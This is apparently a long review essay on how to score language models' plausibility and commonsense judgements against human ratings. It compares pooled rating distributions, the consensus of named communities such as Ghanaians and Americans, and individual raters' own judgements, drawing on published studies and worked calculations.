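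|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.61 | infinite | 1.6 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | infinite | 2.0 |
| Half 2, half 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.00 | infinite | 1.0 |
| Each rating equally often | 3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.32 | 0.4 |
| 40/0/20/0/40 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.52 | 0 |

Total variation and Wasserstein distance rank the imperfect systems differently. Always answering 1 scores better than always answering 3 on total variation, because more people chose 1, but worse on Wasserstein distance. The system that alternates between 2 and 4 comes last on total variation but second among the imperfect systems on Wasserstein distance. Plausibility ratings have a natural order, so it seems wise to report a measure that takes it into account, such as Wasserstein distance.

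A small distance can also hide a serious omission. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people split 70/20/10 over three answers and a system splits 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the system never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. They recommend checking separately for missing minority answers. They also warn that different ways of obtaining a system's distribution are not interchangeable. These include sampling many answers, reading the probabilities the system assigns to each option and asking it to estimate percentages.

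### Whether models reproduce human spread

Models did poorly at matching the spread of human labels in a large test on emotions. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". They had four language models label each comment 40 times, then compared the share of each label with its share among the human labels. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was between 0.45 and 0.59. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, came closer to the human labels, at 0.30, after training on labels from the same collection, which may have included some of the test comments.

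The language models were also poor at identifying which comments people disagree about. The spread of each model's labels correlated with the spread of human labels at between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence, largely because it chose "neutral" more often than people did. In a second test, with sentences rated from 1 to 5 for qualities such as pleasantness, it again had the smallest average error, but its ratings varied only about half as much as people's, which made it a little like the system that always answers 3.

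Inoshita and colleagues then used some of the human labels to correct the models' shares. This reduced the divergence by 12–14% for three of the models and by about 1% for Qwen3-8B, but all four still had much higher divergence than RoBERTa.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Each comment had only three to five raters, so even a perfect model of the population would not have matched their shares exactly. The researchers also chose the comments so that in a quarter of them no two raters shared a label, compared with 6.3% in the whole collection. All four models were small, so the results do not show how well the strongest current models would do. Twenty-eight emotions are also harder to match than five degrees of plausibility. The warning that a model can score well by avoiding extreme answers probably applies to plausibility ratings too.

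*Arbiters of Ambivalence* is closer to the topic of plausibility. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on ten sets of questions that divide people. One set came from a collection in which 100 people per item had chosen the more likely of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end. In one story, a man buys a rooster, and it turns out that roosters crow whenever they feel like it. Raters had to decide whether it was more likely that the rooster never crowed or that the man built it a house in the backyard. The researchers kept only items on which no more than 70% of people chose the same answer.

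When the models answered a question directly, they often called it debatable. When they judged two short arguments against each other, one for each side, they called far fewer ties. On the story items, the share of neutral verdicts fell by 8 to 80 percentage points, depending on the model. When the models scored each argument separately, four of the five gave neutral verdicts on these items more often than when answering directly. The more decisive a judge was, the less its verdicts resembled the human distribution.

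That last result partly follows from the choice of items. If between 50% and 70% of people prefer one explanation, a judge that always picks a side is at least 0.3 away from them in total variation, while a judge that calls every contest a tie is at most 0.2 away, even without reading the story. The judges were also told to consider qualities such as depth and helpfulness, so a verdict might reflect the better-written argument rather than the more plausible explanation. The study shows that a model's neutrality depends on how an evaluator questions it, but it offers less evidence on whether any of the models could predict how people would divide.

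### How many raters it takes

A spread is harder to estimate than an average. The standard error of a share, or its typical sampling error, is √(p(1 − p) / n) for *n* raters. When the true share is near one half, the standard error is 0.22 with five raters and 0.07 with fifty. If a population splits 40/0/20/0/40 across five rating levels, a system that matches this split perfectly will still differ from the ratings of five randomly chosen people by an average of 0.23 in total variation, and from those of fifty people by about 0.08. Many plausibility datasets have only three to five raters per item, which is too few to judge a system's match on any single item.

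Aroyo and Welty found that 15 workers per sentence were enough for the distribution of votes to stabilize, while 10 were not. But they judged this from votes pooled across 30 sentences, and it would take more workers to estimate the vote shares for a single sentence.

One way to limit the cost is to collect more ratings per item on fewer items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that for every dataset they tried, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough to compare two models on at least one measure. This nearly always required more than ten raters per item. Measures that use the whole distribution of ratings gained the most from extra raters.

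In a follow-up study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) made more realistic assumptions. They accounted for the same people usually rating many items, so that each person's habits affect all the items they rate. They used safety ratings that 123 people had each given to the same 350 chatbot conversations. By resampling these ratings, they simulated one model that answered just as people did and another with 30% of its answers altered at random. Distinguishing the two models took 1,000 ratings with Jensen–Shannon distance, best arranged as 100 raters for each of ten conversations, and 5,000 ratings with accuracy against the majority vote.

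Using the full spread therefore took fewer ratings in this case, although it took many more raters per item than usual. For a set of social media comments rated for toxicity, however, the same measure again needed 1,000 ratings but worked best with ten raters per comment. Nobody has shown which case plausibility resembles more. The simulation also spread the bad answers evenly over all items, whereas a real model may fail only on certain kinds of story, which a ten-item test could easily miss.

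### Error in the spread, and the choice of raters

Averaging handles careless answers clearly better than scoring against the full distribution does, because adding raters does not remove those answers from the distribution. Suppose everyone thinks a sentence deserves a 3, but each person mistakenly clicks 2 one time in ten and 4 one time in ten. The mean is still 3, because the mistakes cancel. But the distribution is 0/10/80/10/0 however many people take part, so a system that correctly answers 3 every time is 0.2 away from it and could score better only by imitating the mistakes.

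Plank accepts that separating errors from real variation is an unsolved problem, but cites evidence that there is plenty of real variation. In one of the cited experiments, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20% of items about what follows from a sentence. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors. The share of errors could well be higher for plausibility, where personal taste explains less of the disagreement.

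Evaluators can also remove unreliable raters without removing every dissenter. Aroyo and Welty looked for workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker, so two people who shared an unusual reading would both pass. They left the least clear sentences out of this check to avoid penalizing workers for disagreeing about ambiguous text, and report that it was more than 90% effective at finding poor workers. The check would still penalize a careful worker whose unusual view nobody else shared.

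Ying and colleagues would deliberately keep some errors, because a system meant to resemble people should make the mistakes people make. By that standard, it should sometimes get the bakery's location wrong. This is reasonable for a program that simulates readers in an experiment, but a person asking for directions needs the correct answer.

The spread also depends on who provides the ratings. Eight psycholinguistics students and a national sample could produce different shares, both of them precise. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting ratings as a survey would, by defining the population, recruiting people from each part of it, and weighting the answers if some groups are underrepresented. They note that the makers of major language models have almost stopped reporting who their raters are.

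Even a good sample can hide differences between groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of people in one group and 20% in the other choose answer A. A model that reverses the two groups correctly predicts a 50/50 split overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 0.6 in total variation. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model predicts either group's answers accurately has to score the groups separately.

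### When a system must give one answer

A person who asks whether a story makes sense usually wants a single answer. A system that picked its answers at random to match the 40/0/20/0/40 split could tell the same user on Monday that an event was impossible and on Tuesday that it was very likely. The population gives both answers, but few people would contradict themselves like this. Ying and colleagues suggest that a model should produce the spread by representing many people, each of whom is consistent. An evaluator could test for this without exposing users to random answers.

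A single reply can also describe a disagreement. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which must issue one binding ruling even when its judges disagree. The majority decides the case, and the court records the dissenting opinions, which keeps it accountable and may help later courts. A system could similarly rate one reading of a story as more plausible and add that many readers interpret it the other way. An evaluator could then check the system's choice against the majority view and its description of the disagreement against the full spread of ratings.

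Unlike a judge's dissent, a rating of 5 comes without reasons, so the share of raters who chose each rating doesn't show why they chose it. Wu and Bodhwani note that a model can match how often people give each answer without having recovered their reasons. To check the reasons as well, evaluators would have to ask raters to explain their ratings.

Some decisions require a single choice even when raters disagree. In Kraus and Kroll's case study, for example, a company had to choose between two chatbot filters. The company could have used the spread of ratings to see how contested the choice was, but it still needed a rule for turning the ratings into one decision.

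## The case for the consensus of a named community

An evaluator can also choose a particular group, such as adults in Ghana, and measure how well a model's judgments match what that group agrees on. Supporters hold that what seems obvious depends on what the people around you know and do. Two groups can each be nearly unanimous and still give different answers, and pooling their ratings hides this.

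The anthropologist Clifford Geertz described common sense as a cultural system in 1975, and Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) build on that tradition in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. By their definition, a person has common sense only if their beliefs match those their community shares. A model's score for common sense therefore means little until the evaluator names the community it refers to.

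### How much common sense people share

Common sense is usually defined circularly, as what sensible people believe, with sensible people defined as those who have common sense. Whiting and Watts avoided this circularity by measuring how far people agree, in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They collected 4,407 statements that might pass for common sense, and 2,046 people rated 50 each. According to *Common Sense* (2024), a news report on the study, only 6.6% of the statements met the strictest standard, which requires everyone to agree, and about 44% met a threshold of 75%.

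Unanimity is an unreliable standard when about 23 people rate each statement. If raters clicked the wrong answer just 2% of the time, a statement that everyone accepts would fail to get unanimous acceptance 37% of the time. Even with no misclicks, a statement that one person in twenty rejects would get unanimous acceptance 31% of the time. The 6.6% is therefore a rough figure, and the 44% is probably the better guide to how much people share.

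People agreed most about plainly worded facts, such as "triangles have three sides", and least about abstract claims, such as "perception is the only source of knowledge". Plausibility items about everyday physical events are more like the plainly worded facts, so people should agree on them more than they did on this collection as a whole.

Whiting and Watts also asked how many people share a whole set of beliefs. Their measure, as Penn Today explains, pairs a share of the population, *p*, with the share of claims, *q*, on which those people all agree. Since nobody could rate all 4,407 statements, they trained a statistical model to fill in the missing answers, according to *Commonsensicality*, an article from CSSLab, their research group at the University of Pennsylvania. For 50 selected claims, about 8% of people agreed on a quarter of the claims and almost nobody agreed on half, according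 to Liu's slides on the study, *Whiting and Watts (2024)* (Liu, 2024).

People can agree fairly well about each claim even when hardly any two of them agree about every claim. Suppose 80% of people give the most common answer to each claim, independently of their other answers. Only 7% of them will give the most common answer to all of 12 claims, and fewer than 1% to all of 25. An evaluator who scores a model one claim at a time needs agreement only on individual claims.

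Skill at reading other people's feelings affected how closely a person's answers followed the majority, but age, sex, income and politics had little effect. This means that no demographic or political group was much more conventional than the others, but communities within the United States may still hold different beliefs. Two groups of equal size could disagree about many statements and still have the same average score if each was in the majority about half the time.

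### Consensus and awareness

Nguyen and colleagues used the same statements and human ratings to evaluate language models. The raters had answered two yes-or-no questions about each statement: whether they agreed with it, and whether they thought most other people would. The second question matters because people rely on shared knowledge only when they expect others to have it. These expectations can be wrong. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* reports that people overestimated how many others agreed with religious statements but were almost exactly right about technical ones.

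Each statement receives three scores between 0 and 1:

consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

awareness = share who correctly predict the majority's answer

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

For example, 22 people rated the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country". Nineteen of them (86%) agreed, which is 36.4 percentage points above an even split. Doubling this gives a consensus of 73%. Twenty-one of the 22 expected most others to agree, so awareness is 95%. The square root of 0.73 × 0.95 is 0.83, so the statement is 83% commonsensical for this group.

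Consensus measures the distance from an even split in either direction, so a statement that everybody rejects also has a consensus of 1. The combined score is the geometric mean of consensus and awareness, which stays low if either is low. A statement that splits people evenly therefore scores 0 even if everyone guesses the majority correctly. When Nguyen and colleagues put the same two questions to GPT-3.5, it gave a 95% probability to agreeing with the statement but 40% to the view that most people would agree. Consensus was 90% and awareness was 40%, so the combined score was 60%, compared with 65% for an ordinary average.

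The scores for a person or a model have the same names but are defined differently. Consensus is the share of statements on which the person's or model's own answer matches the majority's, and awareness is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's answer. The overall score is again the geometric mean of the two. The raters' majority answer counts as correct, so no answer key is needed.

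Agreeing with a statement is not always the same as finding it plausible. About 29% of the statements came from two collections of everyday knowledge built for AI research, and many of these resemble plausibility items, such as the claim that a person who accepts a job intends to be employed. Other statements were aphorisms or lines from political campaign emails. Someone who disagrees that "we should support abortion and woman's right to choose" is expressing a value rather than a judgment about what is likely to happen.

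### How 35 models compared with people

Nguyen and colleagues tested 35 models, treating each as one more person taking the survey. For a fair comparison, they scored each model against each person on the 50 statements that person had rated. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of people. Twenty-five of the 35 models, including GPT-5, ranked below the human median. The table gives some of the models' scores over all 4,407 statements. The median person scored 79.4%.

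| Model | Released | Consensus | Awareness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |

Flan-T5-XXL, a small model from 2022, surprisingly scored higher than GPT-5. Within model families, larger models tended to score higher, by about 8.6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in size, but the most capable models were not the most conventional. GPT-5 trailed Flan-T5-XXL by eight points on consensus but only slightly on awareness. It could often predict the majority opinion even when its own answer contradicted it.

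The choice of statements may explain part of this. Models most often gave different answers to the two questions when the statement was an aphorism, and a careful reader could well disagree that "the miracles of earth are the laws of heaven". Almost all the models scored higher on facts and on statements about the physical world. But people also agreed more about such statements, so it is unclear whether the models would rank higher among people on a test that used only these.

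The comparison slightly favors humans, because each person's own vote helped decide the majority. Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the scores with each model's vote included, and most rose by one or two points. That would put only one more model above the human median, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

The results are also dated. People gave their ratings in September 2022, and the models came out between October 2022 and August 2025, most of them in 2023 or 2024. These models are several generations behind the current ones, but GPT-5's low score is a reason not to assume that newer models do better on this measure.

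### Simulated populations and the limit set by human agreement

In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues treated each model as a simulated population. If a model gave a 70% probability to "yes", they counted this as 70% of the population agreeing. They then calculated each statement's commonsensicality in that population and compared it with the human score. Falcon-180B's scores had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.43. The correlation for GPT-4o was only 0.13.

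To estimate how much agreement was reasonable to expect, the researchers randomly split the human raters into two halves, scored every statement separately within each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The average correlation over 1,000 splits was 0.60, even though both halves came from the same population and rated the same statements. A model should not have to match a set of human scores perfectly when another random group from the same population cannot.

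However, 0.60 is not the highest correlation a model could reach. Each half had only 11 or 12 raters per statement, while Nguyen and colleagues compared the models with the full sample, whose scores are more reliable. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, estimates the correlation between two samples of the full size:

2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

If a model knew the population's true scores, only the sample's scores would contain sampling error, and the model's correlation with the full sample would be about √0.75, or 0.87. These figures are approximate, but Falcon-180B appears to have reached about half of the highest possible correlation, which is a worse result than the comparison with 0.60 implies.

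Nguyen and colleagues see the correlation of 0.60 as evidence of how varied human common sense is, but small samples are also partly responsible. If 80% of a population agrees with a statement, the share in a group of 11 or 12 will typically be off by about 12 percentage points, and the consensus score by twice as much. By the same formula, halves with 100 raters per statement would have a correlation of about 0.93. Recruiting more raters would therefore raise the limit and let evaluators hold models to a higher standard.

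Models differ in what they get wrong, so combining them helps. A formula that used the scores from all 35 simulated populations predicted 36% of the variation in the human scores, compared with at most 17% for any single model. About 75% should be predictable in principle. A more basic problem was that many of the models gave probabilities that were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so their simulated people were almost unanimous about statements that divide real ones. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions and please users also pushes them towards a single answer.

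### When the majority is wrong

A score based on the majority's answer rewards conformity. On an item like the bakery, a model that answered correctly would lose consensus points if most raters in the community were wrong. If the majority were wrong about one statement in ten, a model that always answered truthfully and always predicted the majority would score √(0.9 × 1.0), or 95%. A model that shared all the majority's mistakes would score 100%.

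The penalty is small in this example, but it favors the worse model. One remedy is to check facts against the world and use the community only when the evaluator wants to know its opinion. Another is to report a model's awareness of common beliefs separately, because a combined score hides the fact that a model can reject a false belief and still know that most people hold it. That knowledge is useful to a teacher or a doctor who has to correct a common mistake.

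Majorities can also be narrow. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up". If the population is divided in the same proportions, another 21 people would produce the opposite majority about one time in four. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement but predicted that most people would agree, so it lost the point for consensus and got the point for awareness. A model loses as much for disagreeing with those 12 people as for rejecting a statement that everyone accepts. A single gold label has the same weakness, and limiting the raters to one community does not remove it.

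### Ghana and the United States

Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024), in *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, show most clearly how the answer to a question can depend on the community. They took 200 questions from three common tests of everyday knowledge and rewrote them for Ghana and for the United States. For example, a question about saving coins mentioned pesewas in one version and pennies in the other. Their approach draws on cultural consensus theory, which holds that the correct answer for a culture is the one its members agree on.

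They recruited 140 volunteers from Ghana and 101 from the United States, who helped to build the test in three steps:

1. Members of each group wrote right and wrong answers to the questions.
2. Raters scored the plausibility of each answer from 1 to 5.
3. Raters chose the best of four answers: the most and least plausible from each country.

The two groups often had different favorites. For saving coins, Ghanaians gave the highest possible rating to a susu box, and Americans gave it to a piggy bank. For drying herbs, Ghanaians preferred leaving them in the sun, and Americans preferred a food dehydrator. Agreement within each group was high, with an alpha of 0.78 for Ghanaians and 0.86 for Americans on the final choice. If the researchers had asked everyone the same question about coins and pooled the votes, the susu box would probably have won because more Ghanaians had volunteered.

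The high agreement is partly a product of the design. Acquaye and colleagues required 75% of raters to choose the answer that had earlier received the highest rating, and they dropped the 50 of 225 questions that fell short. Only four to seven people answered each question, so an answer that only half the population prefers would still pass 31% of the time with four raters and 6% of the time with seven.

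The study also cannot show how often the two countries differ. The first author, who is Ghanaian, picked the original 200 questions because she expected Ghanaians to reject the official answer. When both groups favored similar answers, the researchers moved down the list until they found a contrast. The resulting set is a good test of whether a model can tell the two countries apart, but a random sample would surely contain far more agreement.

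Models tended to choose the American answers. When a question gave no hint of a country, Llama-3-70B (2024) chose the American answer 69% of the time and the Ghanaian one 23%. It chose them equally often when it was given the answers without the question, so the wording of the answers does not explain the preference. With Ghanaian cues in the question, it chose the Ghanaian answer 60% of the time, and with American cues it chose the American answer 77% of the time. It evidently had a good deal of information about Ghana but defaulted to an American setting unless the question suggested otherwise. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may have a weaker preference.

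A universalist can accept all of this and reply that the questions were incomplete. One item is about how Kojo can make Bronya, the Ghanaian Christmas, more magical for his family. The favored answer is plenty of food, drinks and games, which an American who knows Ghana could also give. On this view, the answer depends on where the scene takes place, and anyone with the relevant knowledge should agree on it once the question states the setting.

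The study does not rule this out, because each group answered questions about its own country. Acquaye and colleagues did not test whether Ghanaians and Americans would disagree about a scene that both knew to be in Accra. But people who ask a model for advice rarely mention where they live, since what is normal around them seems too obvious to state. If an evaluator's question also leaves out the country, the evaluator has to decide whose normal life the model should assume, and the universalist reply does not settle that.

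### Who belongs to the community

The approach requires someone to choose the community, and researchers often settle for the people they can reach. Nguyen and colleagues write about humans in general, but they note that their raters were English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Nearly all lived in the United States, about 80% were white, and 62% had at least a four-year degree. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost two to one. GPT-4o ranked below two thirds of these people, and the researchers do not know how it would rank among American college students.

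The survey question about "most other people" did not name a community either. One rater may have thought of Americans, another of friends and colleagues. Awareness scores could therefore be low because raters had different people in mind, even if each knew their own circle well. A question such as "Would most adults in Ghana agree?" would be easier to interpret, and an evaluator could ask a model it too.

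A country is also a crude way to define a community, because a national consensus can override minorities just as a worldwide majority vote can override a nation. Acquaye and colleagues warn that Ghana's largest ethnic groups may have outvoted smaller ones, and that the study's volunteers were mostly young. Arabic speakers, who are spread over many countries, also disagree among themselves.

*Global PIQA* (2025) uses finer divisions, testing knowledge of everyday physical tasks in more than 100 language varieties. For one part of it, native speakers wrote the questions in their own language instead of translating them from English, so they could choose topics that matter where they live. But most of the writers were language-technology researchers, whose habits may differ from those of other speakers. One person's idea of what is obvious in a community is also weaker evidence than a survey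 of its members.

Smaller communities are likely to agree more, but they are harder to survey. Crowdsourcing sites were largely unavailable in Ghana, so Acquaye and colleagues relied on volunteers and had few raters per question. Dividing those volunteers by region, age or ethnic group would have left almost nobody in some groups. Some disagreement would also have remained, because even members of a close community differ in what they find likely, and nobody can predict from the group's consensus who will dissent.

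## The case for each person's own judgement

Even a close-knit community contains people who disagree with its consensus, and a chatbot's reply usually goes to one reader. Individualists conclude that an evaluator should ask whether that reader finds the reply plausible. A reply that 90% of people would accept is still a bad reply for someone in the other 10%.

Any target that pools ratings will be wrong for some readers. Even a system that matches the full distribution of ratings can predict individual ratings badly. Suppose five people rate a sentence 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. The system could answer 5 to the two people who chose 1, 3 to the person who chose 3, and 1 to the two who chose 5. The distribution would match exactly, but the answers would be four points off for four of the five people. An evaluator would notice this only by comparing each answer with the rating of the person who received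 it.

The argument is weaker when the person asking wants to know what other people think. A novelist who asks whether a plot twist is believable probably cares more about her audience's opinion than her own, so pooled ratings from many readers suit her question. Individual judgement is a better standard when someone asks a model to continue a story for their own enjoyment.

### Choosing whose views count

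Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed an early compromise in *Jury Learning*. Their system, which they tested on ratings of how toxic online comments are, predicts each rater's opinion and lets an evaluator choose whose predicted opinions count. They cite a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.73 once researchers took account of opinions outside the majority.

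Their model learned from the ratings of 17,280 people, most of whom had rated only about 20 comments each. It predicts how each person would rate a new comment, using that person's earlier ratings and those of people from the same groups. The evaluator then describes a jury, usually of twelve people, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

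Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for this system. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original data and changed the verdict on 14% of comments. On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on pooled ratings. Some of this gain may reflect raters' habits in using the scale, since Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each rater already made predictions far more accurate.

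Predicting each rater's ratings also improved predictions of the average rating. The jury model's error was 0.27, against 0.41 for a standard classifier, so even someone who wants a single ground truth might want to model raters separately.

Jury learning still produces one verdict for everybody, including readers who disagree with the jury, but it makes the choice of jurors explicit. For toxicity, there is a good argument for giving more seats to the people abusive comments target. The equivalent argument for plausibility would rest on experience, so an evaluator might fill most of the seats with nurses for a story set in a hospital.

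### One person's ratings against a crowd's

A person's own rating is not always the best guide to what that person thinks, because any single rating may contain a momentary error. The three-part model of a rating shows when other people's ratings are a better guide. Suppose we want to estimate one person's lasting view of an item, which is the item's average standing plus that person's lasting difference from it. Let T be the variance (the average squared size) of these lasting differences across people, and let S be the variance of their momentary errors.

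Suppose an evaluator uses the mean rating of *n* other people. The average standing is the same for everyone, so it causes no error. But the mean leaves out the person's own lasting difference, which adds T to the average squared error. It also contains the other people's lasting differences and slips, and these add (T + S) / *n*, because averaging over *n* people divides their variance by *n*. If the evaluator instead averages *m* ratings of the item by the same person, only that person's slips remain:

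error of *n* other people = T + (T + S) / *n*

error of *m* own ratings = S / *m*

The table illustrates this with invented values, T = 0.5 and S = 1.

| Estimate of the person's lasting view | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| One own rating | 1.00 |
| Mean of 5 other people | 0.80 |
| Mean of 100 other people | 0.52 |
| Mean of two own ratings | 0.50 |
| 5 other people and one own rating, blended | 0.44 |
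| 5 other people and two own ratings, blended | 0.31 |

In this example, five strangers' ratings are a better guide than one of the person's own ratings, but a worse guide than two. Adding more strangers reduces the error, but never below T, which is 0.5, so no number of strangers can beat two of the person's own ratings.

Blending a person's own rating with the crowd's usually works best because their errors have unrelated causes and partly cancel. The crowd doesn't share the person's view, while the person's own rating may contain a slip. The best blend gives more weight to the source with the smaller error. With one rating from the person and a crowd of five strangers, the person gets 44% of the weight and the crowd gets 56%. If the two errors are A and B, the error of the best blend is AB / (A + B), which is always smaller than either.

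Poorly chosen weights can undo this advantage. Ten of a person's own ratings have an error of 0.10, but giving them half the weight and five strangers' ratings the other half would raise the error to 0.225. An evaluator therefore needs at least rough estimates of T and S, which requires people to rate some items more than once.

The result depends on how large the lasting differences are. If there are none, T is zero and a person's own rating is no more accurate than a stranger's. In the study of dominance ratings of faces described earlier, 25% of the variation was lasting and 38% was momentary. With those values, a single rating by the person has an error of 0.38, almost the same as the 0.376 for the mean of five strangers' ratings. The calculation also assumes that a person's slips are independent, so a second rating given from memory would help less than the formula suggests.

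A larger problem is that readers have not yet rated a new reply, so a system has to infer their view of it from their ratings of other texts.

### Predicting which reply a person prefers

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tested whether language models can make this inference. Professional raters chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies or, in a separate task, the more harmless. They could also answer "neutral". In each task, 21 people judged 100 pairs each. The models saw one to eight of a person's judgements, sometimes with a log of the person's clicks or a spoken explanation, then predicted that person's answers to 60 other pairs. The raters gave preferences, not plausibility ratings, so the results are better evidence of how hard it is to predict individuals than of how much people differ about what is likely.

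The table shows how often several predictions matched a person's answer.

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Models shown the person's earlier judgements | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| The person's own most frequent answer | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| The most frequent answer overall | 45.1% | 34.3% |
| Majority answer of the pair's three raters | 79.8% | 76.7% |

The majority's large lead is inflated because the person's own answer is one of its three votes. The comparison also leaves out pairs on which all three raters gave different answers, so at least two of the three always match the majority. The majority would therefore score at least about 67%, and about 71% if everyone answered at random.

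A fairer comparison would use only other people's answers. The published figures imply that copying one of the other two raters' answers would match the person about 60% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness. That is still more accurate than the models on harmlessness and equally accurate on helpfulness. However, copying works only if someone else has already judged the same pair, whereas the models can predict answers for new pairs.

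The models did learn something about individuals. He and colleagues found that predictions based on a person's own examples were better than predictions based on someone else's, by 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. The models did less well on pairs where a person disagreed with the majority, giving that person's answer 37% of the time on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. Always predicting the majority's answer would get none of these pairs right, but choosing at random among the three answers would get 33% right.

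The researchers' recommended setup, with eight examples and spoken explanations, did better, at 58.1% and 55.8%. Newer models might improve on this, since the four in the study date from 2024 and 2025. The four predicted "neutral" for only 10–20% of the harmlessness pairs, although people chose it for 44%. It is also unclear how high a perfect predictor could score, because nobody judged the same pairs twice and so the researchers did not measure how often people agree with themselves.

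### Faces, artworks and jokes

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reports more encouraging results from ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. People rated how attractive or how similar faces were, how appealing artworks and photographs were, or how funny jokes were. Only the jokes are text, and none of the ratings concern plausibility.

The model in this study represents each item by where it falls on a few shared dimensions, such as how abstract a painting is. It uses a person's ratings to estimate how much weight they give each dimension, then predicts their other ratings from those weights.

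In one dataset, people picked the odd one out of three faces, and 24 people judged each of 1,000 sets. The majority choice of the roughly 23 other people matched a given person's choice 62.5% of the time. A model trained on about 130 of that person's choices on other sets matched it 64.2% of the time. The personal model was more accurate by less than two points, but it didn't require 23 people to judge every new set.

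Personal data are more valuable when average ratings barely distinguish between items. Higashi took pairs of items with nearly identical average ratings that a particular person had rated differently. The average predicted which item the person preferred only 50–54% of the time. The personal model was correct for 57% of pairs of faces, 62% of artworks, 56% and 66% in two collections of photographs, and 54% of jokes. Higashi summarizes the results as 56–66%, a range that leaves out the jokes.

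This doesn't mean that people share a sense of humor. The average funniness of each joke explained just 8% of the variation in ratings, and a method that matches people with similar tastes predicted individuals' ratings better than Higashi's model did. The model may have described the jokes poorly. Plausibility items are also short texts, so it could describe them poorly too.

In another experiment, participants arranged faces on a screen by how similar their personalities seemed. A person's arrangements correlated at 0.295 with other people's average arrangement, and one part of the person's own arrangements correlated at 0.309 with another part. Higashi's model, which blends both sources, did better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.338.

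Higashi mainly asked whether people's preferences differ in strength or in direction. A pooled target will misjudge how strongly a person feels if everyone prefers the same end of a dimension, but it will get the direction wrong for people who prefer the opposite end. Higashi found no clear sign of such reversals for faces. For artworks, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the average on abstract versus figurative art. This share depends on who is asked, since only 7% of a second group, mostly students in Japan and China, preferred abstract works, compared with 17% of the first.

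Plausibility probably involves both kinds of difference. Nearly everyone would say that eating a strawberry is more plausible than eating a pebble, and people differ mainly over how much more. But some AmbiStory items received both a 1 and a 5. Those raters seem to have read the story in opposite ways, though some of these ratings could be mistakes.

### Simulated raters

An evaluator could try to avoid collecting personal data by asking a language model to play each rater. Knoeferle (2026) tried this with plausibility ratings in *ChatGPT-simulated sentence plausibility in event contexts, with teens, younger and older adults*. ChatGPT simulated groups of 200 participants aged 16–18, 18–31 or 55–65, who rated sentences from 1 to 7. Many of the sentences described odd events, such as a ballerina splashing a cellist.

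In the pilot studies, the simulated participants initially differed very little except by age. Knoeferle then told ChatGPT to generate the ratings again and add variation to reflect "other likely participant characteristics". The new ratings varied more, but only because Knoeferle had asked for variation, and the differences didn't reflect any real person's opinions. Even the effect of age was inconsistent. The highest ratings came from the group aged 18–31 in the English pilot and the group aged 55–65 in the German one.

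Knoeferle treats the results as a source of hypotheses to test on people, which seems sensible. The results can't serve as an individualist's target, because a simulated 60-year-old has no lasting view for a system to match. Age is also a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. In the four datasets where Higashi checked, the personal weights showed clearly what people preferred but almost nothing about their age, sex or other background. This is also a reason to doubt that jurors from the same demographic group will think alike.

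### The cost of asking each person

Collecting real ratings from each person takes time. In He and colleagues' study, each judgement took just under a minute, so one person would need about 16 hours to judge 1,000 pairs. Spoken explanations improved the predictions more than anything else the researchers collected, but they added about five minutes per pair.

Individualists can reply that a system needs only a few examples from each person. He et al. found little improvement beyond four examples. Higashi's model learned something useful from 10–20 judgements in most datasets, although the photographs required 100. At six minutes each, eight judgements with explanations would take about 50 minutes, which is a lot to ask of a casual user but reasonable for a paid evaluation participant.

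The evaluator also doesn't have to question every user. A sample of people can each rate a set of items, and the evaluator can score the system against each person's ratings and then average the scores. This average shows how well the system serves people, while a pooled target averages their opinions before scoring. The evaluator still needs real ratings of the test items, since predicted ratings can't be used to check their own accuracy.

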